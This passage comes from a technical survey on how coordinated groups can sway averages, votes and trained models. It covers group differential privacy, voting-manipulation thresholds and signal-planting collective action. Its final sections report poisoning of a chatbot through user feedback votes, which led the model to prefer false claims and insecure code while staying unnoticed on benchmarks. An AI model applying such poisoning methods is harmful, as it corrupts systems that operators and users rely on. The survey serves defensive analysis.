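| Type of guarantee | For one record | For k records |
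|---|---|---|
| Pure differential privacy | ε | kε |
| Gaussian | μ | kμ |
| Zero-concentrated | ρ | k²ρ |
| Rényi, of order ω | τ | about k^1.58 · τ, at order ω/k |

The Gaussian guarantee means that detecting one record's presence is at least as hard as telling a bell curve centred on 0 from one centred on μ, when both have a standard deviation of 1. For a single release with Gaussian noise, ρ is μ²/2, so k²ρ and kμ describe the same loss of protection for a group of k records. An operator who switches to a concentrated guarantee therefore loses no protection, even though the loss is now multiplied by k² instead of k. The Rényi conversion is wasteful because it works only for groups of 2, 4, 8 and so on, so other sizes must be rounded up, and because it lowers the order as well as raising the loss.

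All these conversions ignore the details of training, so for DP-SGD they can require much more noise than necessary. DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), described earlier, draws a random batch, clips each gradient and adds noise. If each batch includes 1% of the records, a group of 1,000 has on average only ten members in any batch, but the general conversion assumes the whole group could always be in the same batch. Jiang and colleagues derive a Rényi guarantee that accounts for the sampling, and in several practical settings it gave the same group guarantee with less than a tenth of the noise.

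Ganesh calculates the group guarantee for DP-SGD exactly, apart from rounding in the software. The number of group members in a batch follows a binomial distribution, and in the worst case their gradients all point the same way and have the maximum length that clipping allows. This gives a known distribution for how far the group can shift each step, and the method combines these distributions over all the steps. The worst case is a fairly natural strategy for a campaign.

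In a test with 2,000 steps, 1% sampling and δ at one in a million, ε grew almost linearly with the group size k, even after ε had reached about 50. Vadhan's conversion gave exponential growth in the same range, because it must start from a far smaller δ for one record to end at one in a million for the group, and a smaller δ means a larger ε. Google's TensorFlow Privacy library used that conversion, and with one common noise setting it returned an infinite ε for every group of nine or more.

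Exact accounting is clearly worth doing for groups of five or twenty. Even with it, the guarantee is very weak for large groups, since an ε of 50 allows a probability to grow by a factor of more than 10²¹. Ganesh's calculation assumes that an observer sees the model after every step. Releasing only the final model might give somewhat better protection, though Ganesh conjectures that the difference is marginal or zero for models like neural networks.

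van Dijk and colleagues report a much slower weakening, with the square root of the group size, for a different training method. They clip the combined update of a whole batch instead of each record's gradient, and they shuffle the data so that each record appears exactly once per pass. However many group members share a batch, they can change its update by only one clipped length. A group of k therefore affects at most k batches in each pass, and because each batch gets its own independent noise, the evidence of the group's presence adds up like the sides of a right-angled triangle, to √k instead of k.

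This would be a poor basis for an influence cap. If nothing limits individual gradients, one account can submit a gradient large enough to dictate the direction of its whole batch. If 100,000 accounts were split into batches of 1,000, a campaign of only 100 accounts would have at least one account in about 63 of the 100 batches. It would control most of the training and be relatively hard to detect.

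For ordinary clipping of individual gradients, the square root holds approximately in shuffled training, but only if the group is so small that two members rarely fall in the same batch. A campaign of 1,000 accounts is far too large here, because each batch would contain about ten members. Van Dijk and colleagues also state in the paper that their proof assumes an unrealistically strong observer and gives weaker guarantees than existing methods.

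Shuffled training has a more basic problem when the noise is low. *Trade-off Functions for DP-SGD with Subsampling based on Random Allocation* (van Dijk and Ertan, 2026) studies a close relative of shuffling that assigns each record at random to one of M batches. The same researchers showed earlier that if the noise, in units of the clipping length, is below 1/√(2 ln M), no meaningful guarantee exists even for a single record, let alone a group. With 100 batches, that threshold is about 0.33.

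### A worked case: VaultGemma

Google DeepMind trained VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model, with DP-SGD from the start. Its guarantee (ε ≤ 2.0, δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰) covers each sequence of 1,024 tokens, or very roughly 750 words.

As calculated earlier, one sequence could raise the probability of some behaviour from 10% to at most 74%. For two sequences, ε doubles to 4. The probability that the behaviour does not occur, originally 90%, can shrink by a factor of about 55, so the behaviour's probability could reach 98%. With five sequences, the limit is above 99.99%. The δ term passes 1 at eleven sequences under Vadhan's conversion and at thirteen under the exact sum. Ganesh's method might keep δ below 1 for more sequences, but if ε grew in proportion to the number of sequences, as it nearly did in Ganesh's tests, ε would still be about 22 for eleven.

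Eleven sequences contain around 8,000 words, which one person could write in a week, and make up less than a billionth of the model's 13 trillion training tokens. It would be very surprising if so little text could steer the model. The calculation shows only that the published guarantee doesn't rule this out, which is no reason to believe it could happen.

A single author can use up the guarantee with fewer than eleven different passages. The training mixture repeats better sources more often, so the same document can appear up to seven times, though for most sources the number is below three. Google DeepMind states that repeated sequences count as separate units. If a document fills one sequence and appears seven times, ε for that document is 14, which allows a probability to grow by a factor of 1.2 million. Long documents also span several sequences, and several short ones may share one,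 so the guarantee doesn't convert directly into a limit per document, let alone per author.

Amer Sinha and Ryan McKenna of Google Research acknowledge this in their 2025 announcement of the model. They explain that VaultGemma has essentially not learned a fact that appears in only one sequence but can generally supply one that appears in many, and they recommend per-user guarantees where the data can be matched to users. A model has to learn from repetition to be useful, and a campaign that publishes the same claim on a thousand websites relies on that.

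Tests of memorization also suggest that differential privacy protects typical passages well but repeated ones only modestly. Google DeepMind gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens of about a million passages sampled from its training data and found no case in which it reproduced the next 50, even approximately. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a large public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.9% for Gemma 2 2B, which was trained similarly but without differential privacy.

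The comparison is rough because Gemma 2 2B is twice as large as VaultGemma, and larger models memorize more. Diwan and colleagues also had no access to VaultGemma's training data, so they couldn't know how often each passage appeared there. In addition, a model can recite a passage without adopting its opinions. A later section covers experiments that directly measure how much data a group needs to change a trained model.

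### When users add the noise themselves

In the systems described so far, the operator collects honest-looking data and adds noise afterwards. In *local* differential privacy, each user's device adds noise before sending anything, so the operator never sees the true answers and users don't have to trust it. Google and Apple have both used such systems to collect statistics from users' devices. The drawback is that coalitions become considerably stronger.

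*Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (Cheu, Smith and Ullman, 2019) explains why, using a classic method called randomized response. Each user has an answer of −1 or 1. (In the running example, a device could round an answer of 0.2 to 1 with probability 60% and to −1 otherwise, so that the rounded answer averages 0.2.) The device sends the answer unchanged with probability (1 + ε)/2 and flips its sign with probability (1 − ε)/2.

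With ε = 0.1, the device sends the true answer 55% of the time. If all users answer 1, then 55% of the messages are 1 and 45% are −1, so their average is 0.1. To recover the correct average of 1, the operator has to divide by ε, which multiplies the average by ten.

That multiplication applies to everyone's messages, including those from devices that skipped the coin toss. A liar who always sends 1 adds as much to the estimate as ten honest users who all answer 1. If m of the n accounts send 1 where they would have sent −1, the estimate rises by

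2m/(εn).

The maximum shift from the campaign's 1,000 accounts rises from 0.02 to 0.2. Even this figure is favourable, because the simple version of the method is only about 2ε-private. To meet the definition with ε = 0.1 exactly, the operator has to multiply by (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1), which is about 20, and the maximum shift becomes 0.4.

Clipping can't fix this, because the messages are already limited to −1 and 1, and if the operator also limited them after the multiplication, the honest answers would no longer average out correctly. Cheu and colleagues prove that randomized response shares this weakness with every local method in which each user sends a single message without any back-and-forth. In all of these methods, m liars can cause an error of the order of m/(εn) when ε is small.

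A coalition can do more damage when a question has more possible answers. Suppose the operator wants to know how often people type each of d words. Liars can then distort the overall distribution by about √d/ε times their share of the users. With 10,000 words and ε = 0.1, that factor is 1,000, so a coalition of around 0.1% of users could make the results worthless. A simple extension of randomized response that sends one bit for every word is worse by another factor of √d, or 100. The most resistant methods compress each user's report to a single bit, which limits how much a liar can falsify.

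Fake accounts gain this extra power only by tampering with the noise. If they enter 1 but let the software randomize it properly, they move the estimate by only the original 0.02 on average. Cheu and colleagues therefore recommend checking that devices run the genuine software, or using cryptographic methods that combine the answers before anyone sees them and so need much less noise. Without such protection, a smaller ε gives each liar more influence on the estimate when users add the noise, whereas it tightens the limit on a coalition's influence when the operator adds it.

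## Estimating how many voters it takes to change a vote

The limits on averages were useful because a small change in an average usually has a small effect. But in a vote between fixed options, the result either stays the same or changes completely, as the median did in the example with two camps, even though the cap gives each account only one vote. The number of accounts a campaign needs therefore depends mostly on how close the other votes are to a tie.

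### A bloc among coin tossers

Suppose the company in the running example asks its users to vote yes or no on whether the assistant should volunteer opinions about elections. Each of 100,000 people tosses a fair coin to decide their vote. A bloc then joins them, with all its members voting yes. The bloc wins unless "no" leads among the coin tossers by more votes than the bloc has.

That lead is zero on average, with a standard deviation of √100,000, or about 316 votes. It closely follows a bell curve, so a bloc of k wins with probability

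Φ(k/√n),

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point x standard deviations above its centre. A bloc of 100 gets its way about 62% of the time, a bloc of 316 about 84%, and a bloc of 1,000 over 99.9%.

A bloc would get its way half the time even without voting, so the votes of a bloc of 100 raise its chance of success by only 12 percentage points, while those of a bloc of 1,000 raise it by almost 50. One extra voter matters only if the n coin tossers tie exactly, which happens with probability √(2/(πn)), or about one in 400. The gain at first grows in proportion to the bloc's size and levels off once the bloc is two or three times √n.

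With ten million voters tossing coins, √n is 3,162, so a bloc needs about 3,162 members to win 84% of the time. That is ten times as many as it needs with 100,000 voters, but its share of the electorate falls from 0.3% to 0.03%. If people really voted this way, large electorates would be very easy to swing.

### Rankings and other voting rules

With two options and a simple majority, nobody gains by voting dishonestly, so a campaign has to recruit voters or create fake ones. With three or more options, voters who rank them can sometimes gain by submitting a false ranking. In *coalitional manipulation*, a group coordinates its false rankings to elect an option that all its members prefer to the one that would have won if they had voted honestly.

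The square-root threshold also holds here. Procaccia and Rosenschein found it in 2007 for rules that award points by position in a ranking, such as Borda count. *Generalized scoring rules and the frequency of coalitional manipulability* (Xia and Conitzer, 2008) extended it to *generalized scoring rules*, a much larger class that includes almost every common voting rule. A rule in this class turns each vote into a list of numbers, adds up the lists, and picks the winner from the order of the totals alone. Under plurality voting, the list has a 1 for the voter's first choice and a 0 for every other option. Instant-runoff voting, which eliminates the weakest option round by round, needs a longer list that records whom the vote would support after every possible set of eliminations.

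Xia and Conitzer proved that if a coalition's size grows like n^p, where n is the number of voters and p is below 1/2, its probability of successful manipulation shrinks at least as fast as n^(p−1/2). If p is 1/4, an electorate 10,000 times larger has a coalition ten times larger, and the upper bound on its chance of success is ten times lower. If p is above 1/2, the probability of success approaches 1. Both results require conditions on how people vote.

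In *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power*, Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz (2012) study coalitions at the threshold size, c√n. They assume that the number of options stays fixed as the electorate grows, that the rule treats all voters equally, and that voters choose independently from the same distribution, which gives every ranking some chance. They also assume that each option's chance of winning doesn't shrink toward zero as the electorate grows.

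Under these assumptions, a large enough c brings the probability that a coalition can elect any option it wants as close to 1 as desired. For generalized scoring rules, they also proved that the probability of changing the result is at most proportional to c when c is small and rises smoothly in between, so there is no coalition size at which an election suddenly goes from safe to unsafe. *Where are the really hard manipulation problems?* (Walsh, 2009) had reported the same smooth curve in experiments with the veto rule, under which each voter votes against one option.

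An odd rule from Mossel and colleagues shows why the restriction to generalized scoring rules is necessary. It numbers the options from 1 to m, adds up the numbers of all voters' first choices, and uses the remainder after dividing by m to determine the winner. The rule treats all voters equally, yet any single voter can always elect any option. Nobody would use it, but it shows that equal treatment alone doesn't protect against small groups.

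An operator who needs a safe coalition size has to calculate or simulate it for the rule in use, because these theorems don't give it directly. Mossel and colleagues' theorem establishes how the threshold grows with n, and they give a formula for a value of c that is large enough, but that value can be far larger than necessary. For two equally likely options and 90% certainty, the formula gives about 91, or 29,000 of 100,000 voters, although a direct calculation shows that about 520 are enough. For three options with all rankings equally likely, it gives 386, which would require more than the 100,000 voters available.

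In *The Impact of a Coalition*, Xia (2022) proved a sharper version for many common voting rules. In a balanced electorate of n voters, the probability that some coalition of up to B voters can manipulate the result is of the order of B/√n until it levels off, so each extra member adds roughly the same amount until then. This result favours the attacker because it allows the coalition to be the best-placed voters in the whole electorate, whereas a campaign has to work with the supporters it has.

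Making the last-placed option win is harder. For most points-based rules with m options, the probability is on the order of (B/√n)^(m−1). With four options and a coalition one-tenth the size of √n, that is about one in 1,000 instead of one in ten, ignoring constant factors, which may be large.

The voting rule also matters somewhat. In *On the average minimum size of a manipulating coalition*, Pritchard and Slinko compared points-based rules by the average size of the coalition needed to reach the threshold in large electorates. Borda count required the largest coalitions for three or four options. For five or more, the rule that required the largest coalitions had each voter approve half the options (rounded down). The result for three or four options counts in Borda's favour, but voters still have the reasons to misreport described earlier.

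### When the others lean one way

Now suppose the 100,000 other voters split 52 to 48 against the bloc. "No" leads by 4,000 votes, so the bloc needs just over 4,000 new accounts to win. It could instead persuade just over 2,000 "no" voters to switch, because each switch cuts the lead by two.

With ten million voters and the same split, the lead is 400,000, so the bloc needs a fixed share of n, about 4%, instead of a multiple of √n. In general, if a share s of the other voters opposes the bloc, the bloc needs about (2s − 1)n new votes.

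Random variation hardly changes this estimate. If each of the 100,000 voters independently votes "no" with probability 52%, the "no" lead averages 4,000 votes with a standard deviation of about 316, so a bloc of 3,000 almost always loses and a bloc of 5,000 almost always wins.

The lean and the random variation are equally large when (2s − 1)n equals √n, which for a 52–48 lean happens at only 625 voters. With 100,000 voters, the square-root rule is a good guide only if the underlying split is closer than about 50.16 to 49.84, and few real questions are that close.

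The theorems contain the same distinction. A 52–48 lean violates the last assumption of Mossel and colleagues, because the trailing option's chance of winning vanishes as n grows. Xia (2012), in *How Many Vote Operations Are Needed to Manipulate a Voting System?*, dropped that assumption and found only four cases. In a large electorate of independent voters, the number of votes an attacker has to change, add or delete is almost certainly zero, of the order of √n, of the order of n, or infinite because the goal is impossible. The result covers bribery and added votes as well as lying, but it doesn't tell an operator which case applies or how large the electorate has to be. (Whether the threshold for a trained model is a fixed number or a fixed share is a matter for the next section.)

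### Why real votes are rarely coin tosses

Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested the coin-toss model against US and European elections and rejected it. If 100,000 people voted by tossing coins, each side would get between 49.84% and 50.16% of the vote about two thirds of the time, and larger electorates would produce even closer results. Real elections in large jurisdictions are close much less often. The probability that one vote decides the result fell roughly as 1/n instead of 1/√n.

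One reason is that real voters' choices are correlated, like the honest answers in the running example. Correlation among honest voters makes a near tie less likely, so a small bloc has less power. *On Penrose's square-root law and beyond* (Kirsch, 2006) examines how dependence between voters affects a related square-root rule for weighting member states' votes fairly. In the coin-toss example, the same correlation as before, 0.0001, raises the standard deviation of the lead from 316 to about 1,050. If the lead still follows a bell curve, a bloc of 316 then wins about 62% of the time instead of 84%.

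An operator who doesn't know the lean in advance can use a forecast. Gelman and colleagues give the probability that one vote decides as

p(0.5)/n,

where p is the probability density of the forecast vote share, and p(0.5) is its height at an exact tie. Suppose past votes suggest an average "yes" share of 50% with a standard deviation of five percentage points. Then p(0.5) is about 8, and one vote decides about once in 12,500 votes, compared with once in 400 for coin tossers.

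The table gives the probability that a bloc gets its way against 100,000 others under each assumption.

| Size of bloc | Fair coins | 52–48 against the bloc | Forecast of 50%, give or take 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62% | almost 0 | 50.4% |
| 316 | 84% | almost 0 | 51% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | almost 0 | 54% |
| 4,000 | almost 100% | 50% | 66% |
| 5,000 | almost 100% | over 99.9% | 69% |
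| 10,000 | almost 100% | almost 100% | 84% |

The cap is one vote per account in all three columns, but the same 1,000 accounts can have nearly total power over the result, almost none, or enough to help slightly.

### Stating a guarantee with a margin

A guarantee for a vote should therefore include the expected margin as well as the size of the campaign. For the forecast in the last column, an operator could write, "A campaign that adds up to 1,000 accounts cannot change the result unless the other voters are within 1,000 votes of a tie, which we expect on about 8% of questions." The 1,000-vote condition follows from arithmetic and holds for any two-option majority vote. The 8% is only as reliable as the forecast, so the operator should say where the forecast comes from.

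As with the median, only the people who answer the question count. If 2,500 of 100,000 users vote and split 52% to 48%, the lead is 100 votes, and a campaign of 1,000 voters can easily overturn it.

A campaign can also choose which votes to target. If a company puts 50 proposed principles to separate votes and the forecast applies to each, 1,000 extra accounts would change about two of the results, on average. Averaging over all 50 makes the campaign's effect look small, but those two results may be on the contested principles it cares about.

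Close votes also give people more reason to organize. Gelman modelled voters who form a bloc, take an internal majority vote, and then vote as one. A larger bloc decides the overall result more often, but each member has less say inside it. Gelman found that the best size for the members is about 1.4√n when everyone tosses coins, or about 440 in an electorate of 100,000. At that size, a member's chance of deciding the overall result is about one in 31, compared with one in 400 for someone who votes alone. When voters' preferences differ, Gelman found that such blocs form only if the electorate is roughly balanced. An operator should probably expect more coordination on close questions, where it takes the fewest accounts to change the result.

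As with averages, a larger electorate doesn't help if the campaign grows with it. Xia also considered an adversary who sees the votes and may alter a fixed share of them. In the balanced case, the probability that this adversary can change the result no longer shrinks as n grows, however small the share. One percent of 100,000 voters is about three times √n, and one percent of ten million is about 32 times √n.

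After the vote, the operator can replace the forecast with the actual lead. If "yes" wins by 2,500 votes and at most 1,000 accounts were fake, it would have won without them. If a campaign instead paid 1,000 real users to switch from "no" to "yes", it accounts for at most 2,000 votes of the lead, because each switch changes the lead by two, and "yes" would still have won. For more complicated rules, the equivalent number is the *margin of victory*, the smallest number of voters who could change the winner by voting differently. Xia notes that this number is important for election audits that check whether errors could have changed the outcome. An operator can also set a minimum winning lead before the vote, which is the idea behind the supermajority rules in a later section.

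## Measuring how large a group must be to change a trained model

After a vote, the tally can be used to calculate how many voters could have changed the result. Training a model produces no such tally, so researchers use experiments to measure the critical mass, the smallest coalition that can change the model's behavior. They let a simulated coalition alter part of the training data, train the model, check whether it behaves as the coalition wanted, and repeat with larger coalitions.

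Most of these studies use a framework that Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues presented in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (2023). Their main example is freelancers who coordinate changes to their résumés so that a platform's algorithm treats them better. They call the coalition a *collective* and don't regard it as an attacker, but the same mathematics applies to a hostile campaign.

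### Planting a signal

The coalition controls a share α of the data, and the firm trains its model on the mixture

P = αP* + (1 − α)P₀,

where P₀ is the ordinary data and P* is the coalition's altered data. Each record has features x, such as the text of a résumé, and a label y, such as a skill. The coalition agrees on a *signal*, for example an unusual character that every member adds to the text, and on a target label y*. If g(x) is the record x with the signal added, the coalition's success is the probability that the trained model f gives the target label to an ordinary record once it carries the signal:

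S(α) = Pr(f(g(x)) = y*).

The critical mass for 90% success is the smallest α at which S(α) reaches 0.9. The group's goal is much narrower than moving an average, because the model may behave normally on every record without the signal.

It is also much cheaper. A well-trained classifier labels a record by the most common label among training records that look like it. The coalition therefore competes only with ordinary records that happen to carry the same signal. For a classifier that learns the data perfectly, Hardt and colleagues prove that

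S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) · ξ · Δ.

Here ξ is the share of ordinary records that carry the signal, and Δ is the largest lead that any other label has over the target label on such records. Δ is never more than 1. (The paper also covers imperfect classifiers, and in 2024 Hardt and colleagues corrected that part of the analysis, so the later version is the one to use.)

Suppose Δ is 1 and one ordinary record in 10,000 carries the signal. A coalition with 0.1% of the data, or 100 of 100,000 accounts, is then guaranteed at least 90% success. If one ordinary record in 100 carries the signal, the coalition needs about 9% of the data for the same guarantee. Both figures are upper limits on the critical mass, because the formula gives the minimum success a coalition can expect.

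Often members can change their text but not their label. Then only members who already have the target label can help, and the sufficient share for a success rate S becomes

((1 − p)/p) · ξ/(1 − S),

where p is the smallest probability of the target label for any kind of ordinary record. With p at 10% and the rarer of the two signals, the coalition needs 900 accounts instead of 100.

These formulas also help settle whether the threshold is a fixed number of accounts or a fixed share. If the signal has a fixed frequency in ordinary data, the number of competing records grows with the dataset, so the coalition needs a fixed share. If the signal never occurs in ordinary data, no records compete with the coalition's, and a single record is enough in theory. In practice, the coalition needs as many examples as the model takes to learn the association, and a larger dataset gives little protection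 in this case.

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on almost 30,000 résumés from a freelancing platform. They trained a small language model more than 2,000 times to tag each résumé with IT skills. Coalitions that could change both text and label succeeded almost perfectly with fewer than 100 résumés, about a third of one percent of the data. Coalitions that could change only the text needed a few hundred. The signal's position in the text hardly mattered, as long as no ordinary résumé contained the signal.

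The coalition needed fewer résumés when the model was better trained. It also needed fewer when the researchers randomized some of the other labels, because the ordinary data then contained weaker patterns for the model to learn. A campaign is probably strongest on subjects where honest users give little feedback or contradict each other.

### Does private training raise the critical mass?

In these experiments nothing limited the influence of a single record. Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2026), in *Crowding Out the Noise*, added such a limit by training with DP-SGD, the method that clips each gradient and adds noise. Their theorem measures success by how close the model's parameters come to a target model that the coalition has chosen. After T training steps, with high probability,

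distance to target ≤ (1 − ηb)^T · D₀ + (σC/m) · Γ · N.

The first part is the *contraction term*. D₀ is the starting distance, η is the learning rate, and b is the coalition's pull, which grows with its share α. If ηb is 0.001, this term falls to 37% of D₀ after 1,000 steps. With twice the pull, it falls to 14%.

The second part is the *privacy penalty*, the distance that noise may add. It grows with the noise level σ and the clipping length C, and shrinks as the smallest batch size m grows. N is a limit on the length of a random noise vector, roughly the square root of the number of parameters. Γ describes how noise accumulates over the steps. In long training it approaches 1/b, so a coalition with twice the pull also halves the penalty.

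Clipping has two opposite effects here. A larger C lets the coalition pull harder, but it also increases the noise.

The theorem assumes a very capable coalition, one that sees the model at every step and chooses its data in response. It must also be able to cancel the honest gradients. For a coalition with 1% of the data, this requires an average gradient that points opposite to the honest average and is 99 times as long. Clipping limits the length of each of the coalition's gradients to C, so the coalition can cancel the honest average only where that average is shorter than about C/99, unless the honest gradients already move the model towards the coalition's target. A per-record cap can thus prevent a small coalition from meeting the theorem's conditions, in which case the theorem can't be used to predict how well the coalition would do.

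A more basic problem is that the theorem alone doesn't show that privacy hinders groups. It guarantees a minimum level of success, and more noise lowers that minimum, but actual success could stay the same, so the claim rests on the experiments.

Solanki and colleagues used four datasets: résumés, handwritten digits (MNIST), small colour photographs (CIFAR-10) and bank marketing records. The coalition inserted a rare character every 20 words in the résumés, changed a small patch or a faint grid of pixels in the images, and shifted one feature by a fixed amount in the bank records. It also changed the label to its target in every case. The researchers trained models at ε = 15, 5, 2.5, 1.5, 1.25 and 1, with δ at one in 100,000, and compared them with models trained without clipping or noise. They ran every combination of coalition size and ε with three random seeds and defined the critical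 mass as the smallest share that brought success close to 100%.

On all four datasets, the critical mass rose as ε fell. The trend held with shorter and longer clipping lengths and, on the two image datasets, with a method that sets the clipping automatically. Because the paper plots success against coalition size instead of tabulating the critical masses, and uses only three seeds, the results are better evidence of the trend than of exact thresholds.

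The table gives each model's accuracy on ordinary test data, with C set to the median gradient length, to show how much accuracy the firm gave up for privacy.

| ε | Photographs | Digits | Résumés | Bank records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 86% | 100% | 96% | 82% |
| 15 | 61% | 97% | 86% | 82% |
| 5 | 57% | 97% | 86% | 82% |
| 2.5 | 49% | 96% | 86% | 83% |
| 1.5 | 47% | 95% | 86% | 82% |
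| 1.25 | 46% | 95% | 86% | 81% |
| 1 | 44% | 95% | 86% | 80% |

Solanki and colleagues conclude that a firm can't rely on privacy to keep out a coalition's influence without making its own model uncompetitive. The results on photographs support this well, since accuracy drops by almost half. Accuracy drops by only five points on the digits and two on the bank records, which many firms would accept. The résumé result is harder to interpret because each possible label is scored separately, so a model can do well by rarely assigning any label.

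The loss of accuracy also depends on the clipping length, C. On the photographs at ε = 1, accuracy was 57% with a clipping length of 0.44 but only 29% with 21.83. On the digits, though, the shortest clipping length gave the worst result. A firm that tuned C carefully might lose less accuracy at the same ε than the table shows.

The experiments can't separate the effect of clipping from that of noise, because every private model uses both and the baseline uses neither. This is their main limitation for someone setting an influence cap. Noise also makes a model learn everything less well, including the coalition's signal, which may explain some of the effect. Hardt and colleagues had already found that less well-trained models are harder to influence.

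An operator also cannot guarantee this resistance. With ε = 1, the group guarantee for 250 records has an ε of 250, which is too weak to rule anything out. In the experiments, one kind of coalition needed more members under private training, but another kind might find a better strategy.

Solanki and colleagues point out that stronger privacy also hides individual members, so people who fear exposure may be more willing to join. In their simple economic model, a coalition can therefore prefer a smaller ε, even though it then needs more members. They chose the model's constants arbitrarily, so the model shows only that this can happen.

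### Rival groups and careless members

A popular system may attract several campaigns at once. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) repeated the résumé experiment with two coalitions, each with its own signal and target label. Coalitions that succeeded almost every time on their own could drop to a success rate of about 25% when another was active.

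Predictably, both coalitions lost when they used the same character for different labels. But in one case, coalitions using different characters also interfered with each other, because the software that splits text into units for the model treated the two characters as identical. One coalition needed nearly twice as many participants as the other to succeed. With a different pair of characters, the second coalition helped the first when both were small.

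Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, give a formula for this. For a perfect classifier, a coalition's success is at least

1 − ξΔ(1 − ᾱ)/α − v · r/α.

Here α is the coalition's own share of the data, ᾱ is the combined share of all coalitions, and r is the share of rivals that want a different label. The overlap v is the largest fraction of any other coalition's records that carry this coalition's signal. Against one rival of equal size, an overlap of 0.1 lowers the guaranteed success by 10 percentage points, and complete overlap removes the guarantee. A rival of any size does no harm if its signal is quite different.

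The formula requires a coalition to know a lot about its rivals. In *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026) derive limits that a coalition can calculate from its own data and partial knowledge of its rivals. They confirm that these limits hold for classifiers trained on synthetic and US census data.

Opposing campaigns may cancel out on a single yes-or-no question, as honest differences do in an average. In a trained model, however, two campaigns with different signals can both succeed, which leaves the operator with two altered behaviours.

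Members also make mistakes. In *Sync or Sink*, Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) had some members of a résumé coalition use the wrong character, put it in the wrong places, or give the wrong label. When members got both the character and the label wrong, the success rate of a coalition with 0.5% of the data fell from almost 100% to below 60%. A coalition half that size in which 10% of members made mistakes did better than the larger one in which 40% did.

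The training set had 20,000 résumés, so the smaller coalition had 50, about 45 of them correct, and the larger had 100, about 60 of them correct. The larger coalition did worse despite having more correct résumés, so the incorrect ones did harm. They probably taught the model to associate something resembling the signal with random labels, which is the same overlap that hurts rival coalitions.

Mistakes in the text alone did much less harm than mistakes in both the text and the label, and large enough coalitions overcame them. The researchers generated the errors at random, but real members might all misread an instruction in the same way.

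An operator's estimate of how large a dangerous campaign must be can depend on how consistently its participants follow instructions. Volunteers forget instructions and improvise. A firm that runs a thousand Sybil accounts from one script avoids these mistakes, so it may need fewer accounts than a volunteer campaign needs people.

### A recommender with a cap that did not help

A coalition can plant a signal that changes a model's behaviour on chosen inputs, but it can also make a system worse for everyone. De Toni, Consonni and colleagues (2026) showed this in *With a Little Help From My Friends*, using data from the Chinese video platform Kuaishou. They studied a recommender that uses clicks on a "Not Interested" button to limit unwanted content. It estimates the risk that a user will reject each video and filters out videos whose risk is above a cut-off. The system sets one cut-off for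 all users to keep the average share of rejected videos below a target.

A coalition that rejects many videos raises this average, and the system responds by filtering more strictly for everyone. If K of the Q users whose clicks set the cut-off belong to the coalition, the expected share of unwanted videos for everyone else is at most

target − (K/(Q + 1)) × (share of videos the coalition rejects),

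or zero if that is negative. Suppose the target is 1%. A coalition with 1% of the users that rejects everything uses up the whole allowance, so the system has to remove almost every risky video from other people's feeds.

The safety guarantee still holds, and other users see less unwanted content than promised, but their recommendations get worse. In the simulation, a coalition of about 40 users, 1% of the total, lowered a standard measure of ranking quality for everyone else by up to 20%, even though its members rejected at most 1% of the videos they saw. When they rejected more, up to 80% of the recommended videos were repeats, because the system replaces filtered videos with ones that people have already seen and nobody has flagged.

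The 20% is a worst case. To achieve it, the coalition has to know the system's internal risk scores so that it can reject the videos with the lowest scores. Coalitions that used public information, such as the number of likes, did less damage. When 0.2% of users rejected 10% of their videos, ranking quality fell by about 10% if the coalition knew the risk scores and by about 2% if it used likes.

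This recommender already has an influence cap. Each user's rejection rate lies between 0 and 1 and counts once, so among 4,000 users, nobody can move the average by more than about 0.00025. The cap works as designed, but it limits changes to the average rather than to the cut-off, which is what users experience. Real users reject only about 0.002% of videos, so even a tiny shift in the average is relatively large and can require a big change in the cut-off. An operator has to check what a capped number controls, because a small change in that number can have large effects further along.

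The coalition couldn't target a particular category of video, though. When it rejected every video in one category, that category lost no more visibility than when the coalition rejected the same number of videos at random. The cut-off depends only on how many videos people reject, so a campaign to silence a particular kind of creator would have failed, at least in this design.

De Toni and colleagues largely solved the problem by giving each user a cut-off based on that user's clicks. A coalition's rejections then affect only its members' feeds. In the simulation, these cut-offs restored much of the lost quality and removed about 99% of the repeated videos. They used recorded data and did not retrain the recommender, so a live platform could behave differently.

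### One user's votes on a chatbot

Personal cut-offs work because each user can have a separate setting. But when a company trains one chatbot on everyone's feedback, all users share the result. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM Hypnosis* that a single user could change such a model for everyone just by writing prompts and voting on the answers, without access to the training data or the model's parameters.

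The researchers simulated this with two small open models of about seven billion parameters and report mainly on one of them, Zephyr-7B. They trained the model on a mix of the hostile user's votes and ordinary feedback. With 200 hostile examples among 2,000, the model preferred false claims about an invented animal or object on as much as 65% of multiple-choice questions, up from 5%. For false financial news, the share rose from 34% to about 81%. Scores on a general knowledge test hardly changed, so an operator who watched only such benchmarks would probably have noticed nothing.

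Success depended mainly on the number of hostile votes and much less on their share. With 100 hostile examples and 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false news 73% of the time. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the hostile examples all push the model in one direction, while most ordinary feedback concerns other subjects and pushes neither way. This also fits the theory of rare signals, since few ordinary users will have voted on the same false story.

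The effect was weaker when the researchers asked open-ended questions about the invented subjects or the false news. Without two answers to choose from, the model mostly reverted to its earlier knowledge. In a preliminary test where 5,000 of the 10,000 examples were hostile, it gave the false answer 16% of the time. Computer code was the exception. With only 200 hostile examples, the model wrote code with a particular security flaw in 60% of open-ended tasks.

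Hillel and colleagues attribute the difference to what the model could already do. Making it favour one familiar way of writing code is easier than making it treat a made-up animal as real. In the running example, the assistant can already offer opinions, so a campaign to make it do so more readily is probably closer to the coding case.

The effect was also much smaller with direct preference optimization, another common method, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. It reached about 11% in multiple-choice tests and 5% in open-ended answers. Commercial chatbots are far larger than these models and may have safeguards that the study couldn't examine, so its numbers do not directly apply to them.

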